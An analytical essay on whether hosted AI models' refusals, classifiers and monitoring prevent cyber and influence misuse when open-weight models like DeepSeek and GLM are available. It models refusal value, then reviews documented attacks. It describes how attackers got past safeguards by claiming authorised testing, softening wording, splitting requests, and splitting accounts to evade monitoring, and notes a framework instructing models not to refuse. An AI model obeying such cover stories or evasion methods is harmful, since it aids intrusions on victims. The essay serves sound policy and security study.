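Now assume that both models succeed half the time (h = o = 0.5) and that monitoring still stops 30% of users. Without refusals, 35% of attempts succeed. If every refused user switches to the open model, half of their attempts succeed, because nobody monitors a model running on a private machine. The bracket in the formula is then 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, so refusals make things worse. If the hosted model refuses 90% of misusers, its refusals add about 13 or 14 successful attacks per 100 attempts.

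If only half of the refused users switch, the same refusal prevents 0.09 attacks per attempt. If 70% switch, it prevents none on balance. When the two models are equally good, a refusal helps only if more of the refused users give up than monitoring would have stopped.

Some real comparisons come close to this case. In Anthropic's exploit-writing test, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview (12% against 14%). With monitoring at 30%, refusing the task on Mythos Preview would prevent harm only if fewer than about 82% of refused users switched to GLM-5.3. In biology, OpenAI's gpt-oss came similarly close to o3, though only on a written test of practical knowledge.

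The negative result supports letting criminals in and watching them only if getting caught ends the attempt. Suppose instead that a banned user is as likely as a refused one to switch to an open model such as GLM-5.3, so that a ban works like a later refusal. The harm prevented by refusing is then s × (1 − d) × (h − q × o). This is zero if the two models are equally good and everyone switches, and it can be negative only if the open model is better than the hosted one.

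So the case for monitoring users instead of refusing their requests depends on whether monitoring can achieve something a refusal can't, such as an arrest or a warning that reaches the victim in time. A company can also refuse a request, record it and investigate the account, which may identify some people before they switch to an open model.

### What a few months are worth

The value of a refusal changes as open models improve. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the moving frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly after someone first reaches it, so a safeguard on that ability is useful for roughly as long as open models lag behind hosted ones. Once they catch up, the network example becomes the same as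 the example with two equally good models.

The lag that AISI measured in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, or from 8 months to 5.5 at the midpoints. If misusers make 100 attempts a month, and a refusal prevents 0.32 attacks per attempt until open models catch up, the number of prevented attacks falls by about a third, from about 256 to 176. This is a rough calculation, since open models improve gradually during the lag and the two ranges overlap.

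The delay is worth more if defenders use it. Toner calls the period an "adaptation buffer", because people know what attackers will soon be able to do and have time to prepare. AISI makes the same case for hacking, where defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems every month, 56% would still be vulnerable after 5.5 months and 43% after 8 months. The repairs would still protect systems after the open model arrives, when the attacks that a refusal had postponed could go ahead.

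The 10% is an assumption, and progress would be very uneven. A browser maker can send an update to most of its users within days, while a hospital may run old equipment for years. According to an analysis in Lawfare, restricting access to a model gives defenders time to sort through flaws, fix them and distribute patches, but AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than developing fixes. Administrators then have to install the fixes without interrupting their users' work. Defenders will therefore spend some of the lag working through a backlog.

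To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay the wide release of a dangerous ability and that researchers forecast it earlier. Even short delays matter when the lag is short. According to The Straits Times, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of additional safety testing, which is more than a tenth of a four-month lag.

The buffer can also end early. Toner gives the example of a new technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Theft could also end it, because someone who stole a closed model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* reported no known confirmed public cases as of December 2025, but warned that security at AI companies may be inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

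Each advance by a closed model starts a new period in which open models lag behind. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no route deliberately built in for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed "The Last Ones", failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

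If no open model could yet do this, a refusal that stopped 90% of misusers would prevent 0.63 successful attacks per attempt on such a network, with monitoring again at 30%, or about twice the value in the first example. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no security staff were watching and a configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But a large gap in ability had evidently opened again, seven months after the jump of April 2026 and about three months after GLM-5.3 had closed most of the earlier gap.

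A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because the difference depends on the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. If open models' lag falls from 8 months to 5.5, progress has to be about 45% faster for them to remain as far behind in ability as before.

### Did open models make the restrictions on Mythos moot?

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos led to a debate about whether governments should require strong safeguards or limit exports of such models. Tom Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), published in the newsletter Seriously Risky Business and on Lawfare, argued in June that this was the wrong debate. He wrote that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that the safeguards on open models are ineffective and easy to remove. He called stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models "an unwinnable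 battle" and thought governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

Uren's argument is strong for routine hacking. If an open model can already do the work, a hosted model's refusal prevents little harm, and his recommendation to improve security would be sensible anyway.

The argument is weaker for Mythos itself. Uren concedes that Kimi K2.5 was worse in one evaluation than the closed models of its time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that attackers can't simply ask an open model to run a fully automated campaign. Those are the abilities that made Mythos worth restricting. When he wrote, the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.2, which scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits.

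GLM-5.3 then came out in August and came close to Mythos Preview, so Uren's claim about that model was wrong by only about two months. By then, however, Mythos 5 was well ahead of both. Restrictions on any particular model will probably become moot, but they may still have some value until then, and whether to restrict the next model remains an open question.

The same edition of Uren's newsletter gives a good reason not to dismiss temporary obstacles. After Operation Endgame, a police campaign against services that spread malware, some of the services returned within three to six months, about as long as the lag between open and closed models. Uren still thinks the takedowns are worthwhile, because criminals must spend time and effort rebuilding their methods and become more suspicious of one another. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. Blocking people from hosted models could also take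 up their time and effort, although downloading another model may be much easier than replacing a criminal supplier.

A more moderate objection is that restrictions do delay misuse, but the delay may not be worth much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* puts the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available at "a few months" at most, and concludes that the urgent priority should be resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. AISI's estimate is not very different. AISI and the institute agree that better defences are important, but the question of how much to give up for the delay remains in dispute. The Lawfare analysis acknowledges that adaptation buffers slow the spread of a new model's benefits.

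How much a few months' delay helps depends on what defenders have to do. It is long enough to patch a browser, but much too short to replace a country's vulnerable industrial equipment. For problems like replacing that equipment, the Knight institute's ordering of priorities seems right, though a restriction can still postpone attacks.

### When small increases add up

The *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases in risk add up, and this applies to the network example too. Suppose five open models come out in turn, and each raises the chance of success with an open model by 4 percentage points, from 10% to 30% in all. Each release adds 0.036 successful attacks per attempt among people whom the hosted model refuses, an increase that a developer might reasonably call small. Together, the releases add 0.18 successful attacks per attempt, which reduces the value of the hosted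 refusal by the same amount, from 0.32 to 0.14.

An assessor could miss all of this by comparing Kimi K3 to the best closed models with their safeguards off. Kimi K3 is much worse than those models at attacking networks, so it would seem to add no risk. But someone whom the hosted models refuse can't use their abilities, and that person's alternative to Kimi K3 is an older open model or nothing. Tse and colleagues say that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces capabilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere", but a capability behind an effective safeguard is not accessible in that sense.

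The same problem arises when a company relaxes its hosted safeguards, because people refused by its competitors can use its model instead of an open one. In the network example, they would succeed 45.5% of the time rather than 10%, and the competitors' refusals would prevent nothing. A company that dropped its refusals because of the substitution argument would therefore supply a much better substitute than Kimi K3.

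The warning about small increases concerns totals, and it doesn't show that any particular refusal is useful. If the open model does a task as well as the hosted one and nearly everyone switches to it, refusing may have no benefit. But where refusing has some benefit, even a small benefit per attempt can add up. A safeguard that prevents 0.01 attacks per attempt prevents 100 attacks in 10,000 attempts.

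### Did refusal training become pointless?

People who call refusal training pointless may mean either that misusers can get past it or that misusers can switch to another model. In the formula, the first claim is about s and the second is about q and o. Much of the evidence about hacking supports the first claim.

Uren describes a case investigated by OALABS Research, which obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled and often gave only vague instructions. He told the models he was running an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording, stressed that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

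If refusals stop 1% of misusers, as this rate of flags might suggest, they prevent almost nothing in the network example, whether or not an open model is available. Uren believes the hacker could easily have done as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that people can run themselves, but this is his judgement, not a test result. The hacker used hosted models, so Qwen's availability doesn't explain why their refusals failed.

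The 1% is probably too low for misusers in general, because OALABS studied someone who succeeded and left behind files about 14 hacked companies. People who gave up after a refusal wouldn't have left such files. Still, the case shows that a simple cover story could be enough, even for someone with little skill. Uren says the case doesn't necessarily prove safeguards ineffective. He sees it as an example of the problem Kapoor and Narayanan described, that you can't tell a user's intent from a request.

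Refusal training on hosted models therefore prevents very little routine hacking by experts. They know how to phrase a request as legitimate work, and most could switch to an open model if they had to. They can also get more out of an open model than its score on a simulated network suggests, because they can plan the attack themselves and correct the model's mistakes.

Novices are closer to the situation those simulations measure, where the model has to do nearly everything itself. Open models are furthest behind there, so a refusal that stops a novice prevents more harm than one that stops an expert. It is unknown how many novices a refusal stops, because some will try a cover story copied from a forum and others will give up.

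Novices who switch can choose from thousands of text models that others have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Sites such as Hugging Face can take these models down. The *International AI Safety Report* considers this a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but not for determined ones. Few novices can run the largest models, so o is probably lower for them than the tests suggest.

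Refusals that rarely prevent a biological attack can still be valuable because a single attack could do so much damage. If a biological attack did a million times as much damage as an ordinary break-in, a refusal that prevented one success in 100,000 attempts would be worth as much per attempt as preventing ten break-ins. This holds even if novices are bad at making weapons, as long as the refusal sometimes makes the difference. If an open model would have helped them equally well, the refusal prevents no harm, however damaging an attack would be.

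### Classifiers

A hosted model's classifiers, the filters that check prompts and answers, can stop someone who has persuaded the model to cooperate despite its refusal training. The company can also update the classifiers after an attack.

The best public evidence that such protections have improved is that AISI's experts need longer to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

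An expert planning a serious attack can easily spend several hours looking for a jailbreak. That may be less trouble than setting up an open model with a trillion parameters, in which case the expert will stay with the hosted model. Novices can't find jailbreaks themselves, so they depend on published ones, which the company can also find and block. Classifiers should therefore stop a larger share of novices than of experts, and they are most valuable for tasks that open models still can't do.

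Open models may also help attackers get past a hosted model's classifiers and refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that attackers can study an open model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, without the closed model's developer seeing their experiments. Even an open model too weak to replace a hosted model could therefore help someone misuse the hosted one.

Classifiers can't detect a user's intent any better than refusal training can. Blocking every request that might be criminal would stop a larger share of misusers, but it would also block the people whose job is to defend servers.

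### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring can use evidence that no single request contains. One request to test a company's server may be legitimate, but an account that extracts data from 14 unrelated companies deserves a closer look. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, Hadley (2026) points out that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what. This partly answers Uren's point about intent, because the developer can check a customer's identity or ask for proof of permission to test a network.

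When the hosted model doesn't refuse a user, monitoring prevents d × (h − b × o) attacks per attempt, where b is the share of caught users who move to an open model. In the network example, this is about 0.17 even if all caught users move. When the two models are equally good, it is zero if they all move and 0.15 if none do. A ban, like a refusal, can therefore lose its value if users switch to an open model, but an arrest can't lose its value this way.

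Monitoring hosted models can also help even when some misusers switch to open ones. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models could use patterns of abuse on comparable hosted services to infer how people misuse downloaded copies. Defenders might learn about a new method from a hosted service and look for it in attacks where they can't see the model. This works only while some misusers stay on services that keep logs.

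Experts are harder to catch because they can hide their identity, split an attack between accounts and move the most revealing parts to a model they run themselves. Careless misusers leave a company much more evidence. The hacker in the OALABS case edited his résumé on a hacked server he was using for attacks, and the file revealed his full name, location and LinkedIn profile.

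## Which models were attackers caught using in the eighteen months after R1?

Attackers were caught using mostly hosted American models. In the best-documented break-ins disclosed between January 2025 and June 2026, they used Claude and GPT models. Chinese open-weight models appear in only a few cases, usually in a minor or unconfirmed role. In the clearest example, malware used a Qwen model through another company's servers instead of running it on the attackers' own hardware. These cases are relevant to the fourth premise of the substitution argument, that people who are blocked from misusing a hosted model switch to an open one.

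### Break-ins with Claude and GPT

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing defences.

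Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, it also shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers to detect this kind of abuse. The model's refusals failed to prevent the attack, but monitoring eventually detected it.

By then R1 had been public for almost eight months and Kimi K2 for two. A state-sponsored Chinese group could presumably have found the hardware to run either privately. It chose an American service whose owner could see what it was doing, which suggests that Claude was better or more convenient for the job. The group may also have run other models where Anthropic couldn't see them.

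In a second case, a lone hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*. The hacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* adds that the hacker used both services throughout, to scout the networks, run commands, work on exploits and analyse the stolen data. The security firm Gambit reconstructed the intrusion from recovered forensic material and held back its full report until 10 April 2026 to give the agencies time to respond.

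The third is the OALABS case, in which a hacker with little skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the hacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was launching further attacks from it. The case came to light because the friend copied the hacker's working directory before cleaning the machine.

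OALABS published the session logs on 16 June 2026. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a blog post about the logs, quotes prompts as short as "recon this". Given such prompts, the models researched which of a company's services were exposed to the internet, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, checked that it gave access and collected the data. They also ranked the stolen data by dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine". TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* says that, according to the logs, the attacker was in Addis Ababa.

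The hacker contributed so little that the models had to plan and carry out the attacks largely by themselves, and open models are furthest behind at that kind of work. A refusal that stopped him could therefore have prevented real harm.

The Mexican and OALABS cases are also useful because the evidence came from files recovered from the attackers, which can show a self-hosted model as easily as a hosted one. A developer's threat report covers only people who used that developer's model. In both cases, the models that investigators named were American and hosted.

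### Malware that asked a Qwen model for its commands

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders were using hijacked accounts and posing as ministry officials. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attachments contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. One of its three versions had a file name that advertised an uncensored AI generator.

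LAMEHUG got some of its instructions by querying Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's API. According to MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of hacking techniques, the model returned one-line Windows commands to gather information about the computer and collect documents from particular folders. LAMEHUG ran those commands and sent what it collected to the attackers' servers.

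CERT-UA published its report on 17 July and attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian government hacking group. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the attribution. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) describes the attack as an apparent proof of concept for putting a language model inside malware.

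This case is the strongest evidence that attackers used a Chinese open-weight model in the period, but it gives the substitution argument little support. The attackers relied on Hugging Face to run the model, and the company could have blocked their access and left the malware without its commands. The model has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, so a state-backed group could easily have hosted it itself.

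The task also required far less than frontier ability. Listing a computer's hardware and copying documents are ordinary jobs for a system administrator, and a closed model would probably have written the same commands if it hadn't been told their purpose. There is no public evidence that another model had refused to help the attackers behind LAMEHUG. They may have picked Qwen because it was free, because it was easy to reach through an API, or to avoid an American developer's monitoring.

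### The FortiGate campaign

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026) describes a much larger attack. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords on devices that required only a password, rather than exploiting a flaw in the firewalls.

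The firewalls' configuration files contained further passwords and maps of the networks behind them. The attacker used these to enter companies' internal networks and, in several organisations, copied the complete database of user credentials. They also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack.

AI models wrote much of the software for this and planned the attacks step by step, with time estimates and expected success rates. According to AWS, the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers. They used one as the main tool developer, planner and assistant, and turned to the second for extra help with moving around inside a network they had already entered. Once, they gave a model a victim's entire internal network layout, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach the machines they couldn't get into.

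AWS doesn't name the two models. Some secondary accounts identify them as DeepSeek and Claude, including The Machine Herald's *AI-Augmented Threat Actor Breached 600 FortiGate Firewalls in Five Weeks* (2026), which is bylined to a Claude model. These accounts may be right, but they are weak evidence for a detail missing from AWS's own report. AWS describes both models as commercial services, which implies that if one was DeepSeek, the attacker reached it through DeepSeek's website or API, or through another host.

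AWS mentions no refusals by either service. It describes someone who used two models together, getting help from one where the other had left them stuck, not someone who switched models because one had blocked them.

The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The models supplied technically correct commands, but when a target didn't match the plan, the attacker couldn't debug the problem or think of another approach, and moved on to an easier victim. An attack like this needs large numbers of ordinary scripts, which the open models of early 2026 could probably have written. Refusals by the hosted services would therefore have helped less here than in the OALABS case, where the models did more of the difficult work.

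Amazon found the campaign because the attacker had left their plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach.

### Chinese models in OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on users it has banned for misuse, including fraud and propaganda. Some of these users mentioned other companies' models while using ChatGPT.

The first such case after R1's release was a surveillance project that OpenAI called "Peer Review". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The group claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services reports about protests in the West. The model named most often in the code for doing the analysis was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small American open-weight model. It was set up to run through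 Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. One of the operators also referred to Qwen and to an unspecified DeepSeek model, but it is unclear what role either played.

The group used a hosted model to build a tool that an open model would then run. OpenAI could see the group building the tool but could not tell whether anyone ever used it. Axios concluded that such efforts will be harder to detect as people do more of the work on models they run locally.

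OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the group behind "Phish and Scripts", whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. Its members used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, fix their malware, and research what they could automate with DeepSeek. They seem to have wanted a system that would read web pages, pick out people to target and write each of them a suitable email. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they built it, or which model they used if they did. Its summary of the case refers to an external API, which would make this another plan to use a hosted service.

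The same report describes an actor that may have moved from one company's model to another's, though not to an open model. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation called "A2Z" in 2024. Anthropic exposed an operation that used Claude in 2025, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor. The actor could have switched to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or used both all along.

Two Chinese propaganda groups chose ChatGPT even though they were well placed to use Chinese models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes one group that blamed American data centres for rising electricity bills and another that attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China, so both had to disguise their location with VPNs. OpenAI says it can't determine why they went to this trouble. It's unlikely that they lacked a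 capable substitute, because they could have downloaded open models that can easily write short social media comments.

### What attackers did after a refusal

One case comes close to showing a user switching to an open model after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the user already had a six-part draft that included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on it, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) also reported.

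About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. The report covered five of the draft's main topics. OpenAI's investigators then found one of its hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, with cartoons that didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI doesn't say that any model took ChatGPT's place. According to the user's other reports, teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The reports also referred repeatedly to models running on local machines, but OpenAI couldn't verify those claims. According to the same reports, the province had 300 people working on such operations, and they could have finished the mostly written plan without AI.

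ChatGPT's refusal didn't stop the campaign, whatever the user replaced it with. That may not have mattered much, since hardly anyone saw the posts. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. But the user's return to ChatGPT revealed the operation to OpenAI, which would otherwise have had little chance of connecting it to the original request.

Other people tried again on the same service after a hosted model refused them. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who had his direct requests refused by ChatGPT. He then asked for harmless-looking components, such as code for converting a program from one format to another or for reading a browser's stored passwords, and probably assembled the malware himself. The hacker in the OALABS case only had to tone down his wording.

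These attackers had little reason to switch to open-weight models, because they could get most of what they wanted from hosted ones. Their behaviour is better evidence of how easily they got around the refusals than of what they would have done if the refusals had worked.

### The count

| Disclosed | Case | Models | Route | How it came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "Peer Review" surveillance tool | ChatGPT; code named Llama 3.1 8B; mentions of Qwen and DeepSeek | Hosted; Llama apparently for self-hosting | OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI |
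| July 2025 | LAMEHUG malware | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Third-party host | Reports of suspicious emails | The Hacker News |
| October 2025 | "Phish and Scripts" | ChatGPT; research into DeepSeek | Hosted | OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | GTG-1002 | Claude | Hosted | Anthropic's monitoring | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | FortiGate campaign | Two or more unnamed; reportedly DeepSeek and Claude | Hosted | Attacker's exposed server | AWS |
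| February 2026 | Campaign against Takaichi | ChatGPT, which refused; claimed use of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | Hosted; claimed self-hosting | User's reports in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Nine Mexican agencies | Claude and GPT-4.1 | Hosted | Recovered forensic material | VPNCentral |
| June 2026 | At least 14 companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Hosted | Recovered working directory | OALABS Research |
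| June 2026 | Two propaganda groups | ChatGPT | Hosted | OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI |

Five of these are hacking cases that someone other than OpenAI reported: LAMEHUG, GTG-1002, the FortiGate campaign, the Mexican agencies and the 14 companies. Attackers are confirmed to have used a Chinese open-weight model in one of the five, or in two if the reports that DeepSeek was used in the FortiGate campaign are correct.

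OpenAI's reports of October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 together contain 16 case studies, counting each headed section as one. Two of the 16 link the misuser to a Chinese open-weight model. In one, the group was only looking into DeepSeek, and in the other, OpenAI couldn't confirm the user's claims.

Across the two sets, 4 of 21 cases had any reported link to a Chinese open-weight model, and use was confirmed in 1. These aren't shares of all the cases that came to light in the period, because the count leaves out Google's threat reports, Anthropic's August 2025 report and OpenAI's earlier reports. Developers also mostly see misuse of their own models.

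Where we know or can infer how attackers reached the Chinese model, they used a hosted service. The only claim that attackers ran Chinese weights on their own machines comes from the user in the Takaichi case. That is also the only one of the 21 cases in which a hosted model refused to help and the operation is known to have gone ahead without it. Nobody has established that an open model took its place.

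## What do the 2026 attacks run on DeepSeek and GLM show?

From July 2026, security companies described several attacks in which a DeepSeek or GLM model planned the work and chose the commands. In the best documented attack, the attackers broke into or took data from ten organisations. Chinese open-weight models had clearly become good enough for break-ins through common weaknesses. There is much less evidence that attackers turned to these models because American ones refused to help. Only one case includes a confirmed refusal, and the DeepSeek part of that attack produced no confirmed break-in.

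### The operator called knaithe

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an operator in Zhuhai, China, who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. The operator ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model use a computer's command line and work unattended. Programs of this kind, called agent frameworks, don't include a model, so the user has to connect one. The operator sent orders to Hermes Agent through the messaging app Telegram.

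Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May in which the operator apparently gave DeepSeek a task and left it to work alone. DeepSeek started with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, because code for attacking it was already public. It found 84 Langflow systems on the internet, including one with a vulnerable version, but the attack needed settings that this system didn't have. DeepSeek then compared ten kinds of software and picked n8n, which companies use to automate routine work. A search listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. DeepSeek sampled about 100, probed about 40 of them and found three vulnerable versions. The attack also needed a web form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and DeepSeek had found none on these or more than 50 other systems when the record ended.

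Unit 42 says the attacks failed by a narrow margin, because only the targets' settings prevented a break-in. There is some support for this in the numbers. If the targeted systems were typical, about 90 failed attempts are compatible with up to 3% of n8n systems being vulnerable, which would be roughly 800 of those in China. But choosing an attack that suits the available targets is part of an attacker's skill, and DeepSeek had begun probing before it identified the need for an open form.

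The operator's confirmed successes came from manual work. They took data from three organisations through a flaw in NetScaler, a Citrix product that manages access to company networks, and ran commands on 11 systems that used the programming tool Marimo. They also spent several days targeting a government body in Malaysia. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) pointed out that Unit 42 elsewhere counted only three successes across more than 460 targets, and that Unit 42 did not explain the difference. On either count, nobody has traced a confirmed victim to the attacks that DeepSeek ran unattended.

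The operator used DeepSeek as a hosted service. Unit 42 lists the settings of each tool, and Hermes Agent sent its requests straight to DeepSeek's own API. Some secondary reports say the operator ran DeepSeek locally, an easy mistake to make because Hermes Agent itself ran on the operator's server. Hermes Agent also exposed the operation by opening the operator's home folder to the internet. The operator also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models in a second tool, again through a company's API, but used that tool for only two sessions.

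### Did a refusal send knaithe to DeepSeek?

Secondary reports also disagree about why the operator chose DeepSeek. Forkast states that the operator chose it because the safety controls on Claude and OpenAI's models blocked the operator's offensive tasks. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, also mentions refusals by Western platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes someone trying out the tools on the market and doesn't mention refusals.

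Unit 42's report contains both explanations. It describes the operator's light use of American tools as consistent with comparing products. It also concludes that the American companies' controls "likely" limited what the operator could do with their models, and that this likely led the operator to choose the most permissive model. Forkast reported this likely cause as certain.

The records for the two American tools are very different. The operator's Claude Code history has ten entries, in which the operator checked the model and the connection and asked for one software installation. None of these gave Claude anything to refuse. The operator's server held no chat logs for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After continued attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI disabled an account that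 it believes was linked to the campaign.

A hosted American model therefore did refuse this operator, if OpenAI identified the right account. Neither company has published the dates of the refusals, so they may have come before or after the operator settled on DeepSeek. The operator also had reasons to use DeepSeek unrelated to refusals. They maintained a tool called 1DayNews, which collects newly published software flaws from 17 sources and uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. Defenders run similar services, and few models would refuse to help with this task. DeepSeek was also easier to reach. The operator connected to it directly, but sent requests to Claude Code and Codex through another company's proxy, which hid where they came from.

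The case shows that a misuser whom OpenAI refused could turn to DeepSeek, as the substitution argument says. But the argument also requires the substitute to do comparable harm, and no one has confirmed that DeepSeek did any here. Unit 42 noticed that the folders the operator had opened to Codex matched the successful manual attacks, though it couldn't verify that Codex had done any work there. If Codex had, the hosted model would have contributed more to the known harm than DeepSeek, despite its refusals.

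The evidence still comes from one operator and one recovered session. Unit 42 found signs of another batch of attacks on an unknown number of systems, but the operator had deleted the list of those systems, so there may be victims nobody knows about.

### Twenty-five operations on GLM and DeepSeek

Unit 42's second case, published in November, is much stronger evidence that attackers can do serious damage with open models. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* reports that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access or took data at ten. Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 calls the activity CL-STA-1238 and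 believes, with moderate confidence, that it was intelligence-gathering linked to China.

The attackers used Cairn, a free framework for testing the security of networks. In each loop, a model reviews the facts confirmed so far, chooses one action and carries it out, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. This repeats until the model decides it has reached the goal or run out of options, or until the operator stops it. The attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. The shortest operation took 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours.

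Thirteen of the operations ran on GLM-5.2, eight on the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, and four on DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of the models refused. Cairn's standard instructions tell the model not to refuse, and the attackers added claims that each job was authorised security testing. This agrees with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 responds to the stated purpose of a request rather than the task itself.

The absence of refusals doesn't show that a hosted American model would have stopped the attackers. The group behind GTG-1002 had used a similar story a year earlier to get Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Monitoring would have given an American company a better chance of catching the attackers. Whether Z.ai or DeepSeek had the same chance depends on whether the attackers used an API or their own copies of the models, which Help Net Security doesn't say.

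The attackers found a way to create valid logins at a US teachers' union, and Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. At a semiconductor company, they guessed a password and created new administrator accounts for themselves. At an industrial standards body, they obtained dozens of working passwords and overwrote a document in a live ballot.

The attacks all relied on familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords, faulty login checks and old published flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of targets without making the attacks more sophisticated. One person, or a few, had attempted intrusions at 19 organisations within two weeks, which would normally take far more people.

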